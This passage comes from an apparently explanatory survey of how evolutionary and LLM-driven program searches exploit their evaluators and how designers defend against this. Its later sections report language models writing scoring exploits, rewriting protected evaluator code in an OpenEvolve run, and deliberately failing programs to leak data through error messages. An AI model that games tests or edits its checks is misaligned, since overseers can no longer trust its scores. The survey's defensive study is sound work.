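Takahama and colleagues' ε-constrained method relaxes these rules by accepting any violation up to ε. It ranks candidates by violation first and reward second when ε is zero, and by reward alone when ε is infinite.

Multi-objective selection treats reward and violation as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Badran and Rockett used this rule for program size and errors. Candidates that no other candidate dominates share the top rank. The algorithm then sets them aside and finds the next group in the same way.

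The table ranks the four drivers from the earlier example.

| Driver | Metres | Collisions | Feasibility rules | ε = 3 | Separate objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 0 | 1st | 1st | Joint 1st |
| Fast | 20 | 4 | 4th | 4th | Joint 1st |
| Clumsy | 5 | 3 | 3rd | 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| Motionless | 0 | 0 | 2nd | 3rd | Joint 3rd |

Like a heavy penalty, feasibility rules rank the motionless robot above the clumsy driver, so a population that starts with only those two may never learn to drive. Setting ε to 3 ranks all four drivers correctly. But ε must be at least 3 and below 4, so the designer needs to know the same collision counts that Smith and Tate's adaptive penalty required.

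With separate objectives, the clumsy driver survives the early generations because a motionless robot doesn't dominate it. The fast driver also survives, and the designer chooses from the set of trade-offs left at the end of the run. In the earlier example where each extra collision added 2 metres, a weighted score could pick the one-collision driver only by chance, but with separate objectives all five drivers stay available because none dominates another. However, extreme candidates can also survive and multiply, as one-node programs did in Badran and Rockett's populations.

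Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking sorts the population in repeated sweeps, comparing neighbours. If both neighbours obey the constraints, the one with the higher reward goes first. Otherwise the algorithm compares them by reward with probability *p* and by violation the rest of the time. Suppose *p* is 0.45 and the population is a clumsy driver with the higher reward and a motionless robot with the smaller violation. The last sweep decides their order, so the clumsy driver ranks first 45% of the time, whereas feasibility rules would always rank it second. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* notes that violation takes precedence over reward whenever *p* is below 0.5.

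*Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) argues that stochastic ranking eliminates the scaling problems of penalties. This is true with one constraint, because multiplying every collision count by 100 would not change the ranking. With several constraints, however, stochastic ranking and similar methods commonly add the violations together, so the designer must again choose weights, such as how many newtons of excess force count as much as one collision. Making each constraint a separate objective avoids that choice, but as the number of objectives grows, fewer candidates dominate one another, which leaves selection less basis for preferring one candidate to another.

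All of these methods also need to measure the violation correctly. The robot that started against a wall and slid along it for 20 metres recorded no collisions, so feasibility rules would rank it first, and under multi-objective selection it would dominate all four drivers in the table.

### Searching for variety

Novelty search drops the objective and selects whichever candidates differ most from earlier ones. Kenneth Stanley conceived it after an accident on Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing the parents. Lehman and colleagues report that Stanley was breeding from a picture of an alien's face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. He and Joel Lehman formalised the idea as an algorithm.

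In novelty search, the designer has to define "different", for example by where a creature ends up. If Sims had used this measure, the first tower to land two metres away would have counted as new, but later towers that landed on the same spot would not have. A clumsy walker that ended up half a metre away in another direction would have survived, even though the towers moved faster. But taller towers would have kept reaching new places, and so would any creature that a simulator fault threw across the ground. Novelty search can stop one exploit from filling the population, but it doesn't treat exploits as worse than other behaviour.

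*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of evolutionary robotics, separates "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which help the search find one. In these terms, a collision penalty is a goal refiner, while novelty search is mostly a process helper.

MAP-Elites keeps a performance score but compares only candidates that behave alike. In *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (2017), the designer first chooses a few measurements that distinguish behaviours, and these define a grid. The algorithm simulates random controllers and stores each in the cell that matches its behaviour. It then varies the stored controllers, and a new one replaces the controller already in its cell only if it performs better.

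In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect the gaits for their six-legged robot. The grid had 15,625 cells, one for each combination of five levels of ground contact per foot, and the algorithm filled about 13,000 of them. When the real robot was damaged, it tried promising gaits from the grid and updated its predictions after each trial. In four damage conditions, it typically found a working gait in about a minute and eight trials. The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait with the same damage.

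One cell required a gait in which no foot touched the ground, and the elbow-walking robot filled it. The evaluation excluded the first few tenths of a second of each simulation in order to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position, so the robot could flip onto its back before foot contact was measured. Sims had used a similar delay to stop his falling towers, but here it made the unexpected solution possible.

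*Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compared MAP-Elites with a standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, on a simulated six-legged robot. In one set of tests, the PPO-trained robots quite often flipped over and walked on their backs. The paper attributes this to the robot's lower legs extending above the knee joints. MAP-Elites reached a median distance of 3 metres in those tests, compared with 1.5 metres for PPO.

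MAP-Elites also found a way to grasp an object with a disabled gripper. Ecarlat and colleagues used the algorithm to collect many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they prevented the controller from opening or closing the gripper, so the arm should only have been able to push the box. Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper in close, and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart around the box, and the arm could then carry it to many positions.

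Both solutions met the stated constraint. To ensure an upright gait, Cully and colleagues would have had to measure the robot's orientation or whether its elbows touched the ground. But the grid made the surprise easy to notice, because a gait appeared in a cell that they expected to stay empty. A search that reports only its best candidate does not give researchers this clue.

### Changing how the evaluator tests candidates

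Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations he had a perfect circuit, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Its performance fell when he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. If he had scored every circuit on several chips at several temperatures, selection would have favoured circuits that didn't depend on a particular chip or temperature.

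Adding noise to a simulator follows the same reasoning. The evaluator varies the starting position, friction or sensor readings between trials, so an exploit that needs exact conditions often fails. Whether an exploit survives also depends on how the evaluator combines scores across trials. The network that exploited the new Q\*bert bug scored poorly in most of its test games, but its average was still far above the previous record, so selection on the average would keep the exploit. Selection on the median would probably discard it, but would also discard a valid strategy that succeeded less than half the time. Noise doesn't prevent a behaviour like Sims's falling towers, which works on almost any floor.

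Cheng and colleagues recommend median scores for evaluators that are already noisy, not as a defence against exploits. They also report that GEPA, an evolutionary system, rejected 89% to 97% of its proposed programs in a network simulation whose start times varied randomly within 10 milliseconds. They attribute the high rejection rate to comparisons between noisy scores, which can make a real improvement look worse than its parent.

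A second simulator can expose faults in the first, and it can be the same program run with shorter time steps. In the earlier spring example, halving the steps would cut the fast spring's energy growth from a factor of 51 per second to about 7, but the slow spring's only from 4% to 2%. Running Sims's swimmers at both step lengths should therefore have changed the twitching creatures' speeds far more than the slow paddlers'. Comparing simulations would not reveal an error that they share. For example, two models of Feldt's aircraft brakes that both left out the tape's elasticity would give the same wrong peak force.

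Cheng and colleagues suggest a cascade of simulators, in which fast ones screen candidates and slower, more accurate ones test those that pass. They recommend this for speed and accuracy, and don't measure its effect on exploits.

Held-out tests are tests that the search never uses. *Evo-Bench* (2026) has language models improve an agent's harness, the code that gives the agent its instructions and tools. It runs the held-out tests only after the search has chosen and frozen its final candidate. If the results went back to the search, the search could start fitting those tests as well.

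*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a similar search. Its system restored the scoring files after every edit, but it accepted changes based on their scores on the same tasks it was optimising. The best harness had a security score of 93.3 on those tasks, but its held-out scores were 86.7 on similar tasks and 66.7 on less similar ones. The paper bases its conclusions on the held-out scores. These use a different measure, so the drop is not a clean estimate of overfitting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gap when its researchers used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They would do a small run, work out why the held-out results were worse than the optimised ones, and only then start a larger run.

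Held-out tests work best against solutions that fit particular test cases, but they may miss an exploit that works on every input, such as the cache policy that kept every token. Poudel and colleagues based 75% of each policy's fitness on a second, larger set of questions, which they call held-out. Two of their four runs from one starting program still ended with this exploit, because a policy that discards nothing does equally well on new and old questions. Both policies scored 95.6, the same as the uncompressed cache, which hinted at the exploit. After the researchers corrected the code and retested both at 88% compression, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, well below the 84.6 of their best policy.

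Checking the output directly is a better defence against exploits that skip the work. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, only the two evaluators that did this had no exploits, though the tasks also differed in other ways. For each run, they went through the log in order and reran a program only if its score would beat the best score that had already passed the check. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. They recommend storing a measure of how much of the task each program completed, which would have made even those reruns unnecessary.

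Designers must also decide what to do with programs that fail a check. Poudel and colleagues reject them, while Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs low scores or trying to repair them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, repairing a program with a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. In another, a program that had exceeded its 600-second limit ran in 2.6 seconds after repair and was the best of the run. A designer can combine the two policies by repairing programs that crash or run too slowly and rejecting those that score highly by skipping part of the task.

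### Reviewing programs and limiting edits

Language models can look for exploits as well as write them. Before an AlphaEvolve run, a critic model checks the experiment for known loopholes, and users try out their evaluation code in a small test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that users found the critic helpful, although it missed some exploits. The study did not compare experiments with and without the critic, and it describes the evidence for such tools as limited.

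Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, make code review part of the search. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each program and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. They ran each setting twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run.

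| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | Programs flagged | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer never raised the best valid score. With the stronger model, that score was the same in one setting and slightly lower in the other when the reviewer was on, so the results don't support their conclusion that the reviewer improves the search with that model. The reviewer also took tokens that could have been used to generate more programs, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the reviewer on.

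Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded score exceeded 10 billion, which only an exploit could produce. A simple calculation would have caught it. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 to find the best valid scores in the runs without a reviewer. An exploit that overlapped the circles slightly and scored 2.7 would pass both limits, but a direct check for overlaps would catch it.

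A reviewer would be more useful on tasks where nobody can write such a check. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many exploits their reviewer missed or how many valid programs it rejected. Because flagged programs cannot breed, selection favours any exploit the reviewer doesn't recognise. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared held-out tests, language-model judges and detection of edits to test files as ways to catch exploits by coding agents. It found that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the harm from exploits or to find every case.

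Limiting which code a model may change can prevent some exploits. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with edits to a marked section and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They observed that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and harder to spot, but gave no rates. One of their programs deleted a memory limit, which could have been kept outside the marked section.

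This works only if the software enforces the boundary. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and put the code that selects tokens outside the marked section. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and the component that applied the edits did not check them. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1,073 was a valid policy that scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, the language model had rewritten the protected code, and the leading program again kept every token. OpenEvolve had spread its programs over 12 populations, each with its own MAP-Elites grid, but the exploit still ranked first.

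Poudel and colleagues propose a fix with three parts: a code change of about ten lines that would reject edits outside the markers, a sentence in the prompt that explains the rule, and checks on the output. They don't report testing the complete fix. They also suggest using a stronger reasoning model, which they expect to be more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. But Ishibashi and colleagues found that the stronger of their two models produced all the flagged programs. The tasks and models differed, so neither study shows whether stronger models are generally more likely to respect such boundaries.

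A program can still interact with an evaluator whose code is protected, as with AlphaEvolve's redefined list. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs in which failed programs sent their error messages back to the model. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator's file was stored, but no program used that information or reconstructed the hidden test cases. In two runs, however, the model made programs fail so that they could return data in their error messages. One of these programs simulated about 150 rules on sequences it had generated and returned the rules' ranking in its error message. The system's designers have since restricted the feedback that programs can send.
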